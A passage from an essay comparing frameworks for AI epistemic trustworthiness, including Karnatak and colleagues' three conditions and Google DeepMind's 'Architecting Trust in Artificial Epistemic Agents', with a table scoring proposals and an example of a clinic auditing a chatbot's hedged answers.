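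Their framework has three conditions, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. Epistemic humility requires a system to tell users the limits of an answer and what to do about them, and to keep doing so when they ask for confirmation. In *Mata*, ChatGPT failed to do this both in its first answers and when asked to confirm them. Epistemic access means that users can inspect the evidence for a claim and challenge it. Links to sources aren't enough. In one test, three legal research tools with access to real sources hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, sometimes citing real cases that didn't support their claims. The third condition, resistance to epistemic injustice, requires a system to take people's knowledge and needs seriously whoever they are. The models that gave doctors better guidance than patients appear to fail it.

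These demands are sensible, and regulators could apply them without a theory of belief. But Karnatak and colleagues don't say how clearly a system must signal doubt or how easy a source must be to check. The access requirement may also be too demanding for individual users. Few customers could assess a study of liver enzymes even with the study in front of them, and they sensibly leave that to a pharmacist. It would often be enough for someone qualified to have inspected the evidence.

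Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research look beyond individual users in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They expect AI agents to carry out research, report news and organise archives with little supervision. They worry that human reviewers won't keep up and that people will lose skills they no longer practise. They think a trustworthy agent needs demonstrable competence, good intellectual conduct, and claims that others can show to be false if they are wrong. They also want technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. Like Karnatak and colleagues, they set aside whether agents have justified beliefs, because agents affect what people know either way. They propose a programme for future work but don't test whether it would reduce errors.

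Here is how the proposals fare against the five conditions for a socially legible mistake:

| Condition | Cochinescu | Karnatak and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim belongs to a speaker | No: the layer records a source, but nobody stands behind the claim | No | Partly: records of origin could help to trace a claim to someone |
| Others can test it against reasons | Partly: wording depends on the source, but the hedging was unreliable | Yes, if users can really check the evidence | Yes, if the claims are as testable as intended |
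| The speaker acknowledges the failure | Partly: admissions match logged changes, which may themselves be wrong | Partly: the system must qualify or revise its answer when it can't support it | Depends on what good conduct includes |
| Later conduct changes | Partly: stored claims change, but the weights don't | Partly: users can correct an answer, with no guarantee that the correction lasts | Depends on developers acting on what tests reveal |
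| Others can adjust their trust | Untested with people | Yes, for a particular answer | Yes, if the evidence of competence is public |

The first row is the weakest, as one would expect of designs that set belief aside or model it only as entries in a store. This matters less for reliance than it seems to, because someone else can vouch for the answers. A clinic that used such a chatbot could have a pharmacist check a random sample of its answers each month, and publish how often the hedged and the plain ones were false. If 40% of hedged answers and 2.5% of plain ones were false, customers would know to check a hedged answer before acting on it. If both figures were 10%, they would know to ignore the hedges. The clinic would have to start counting again whenever the company replaced the model.
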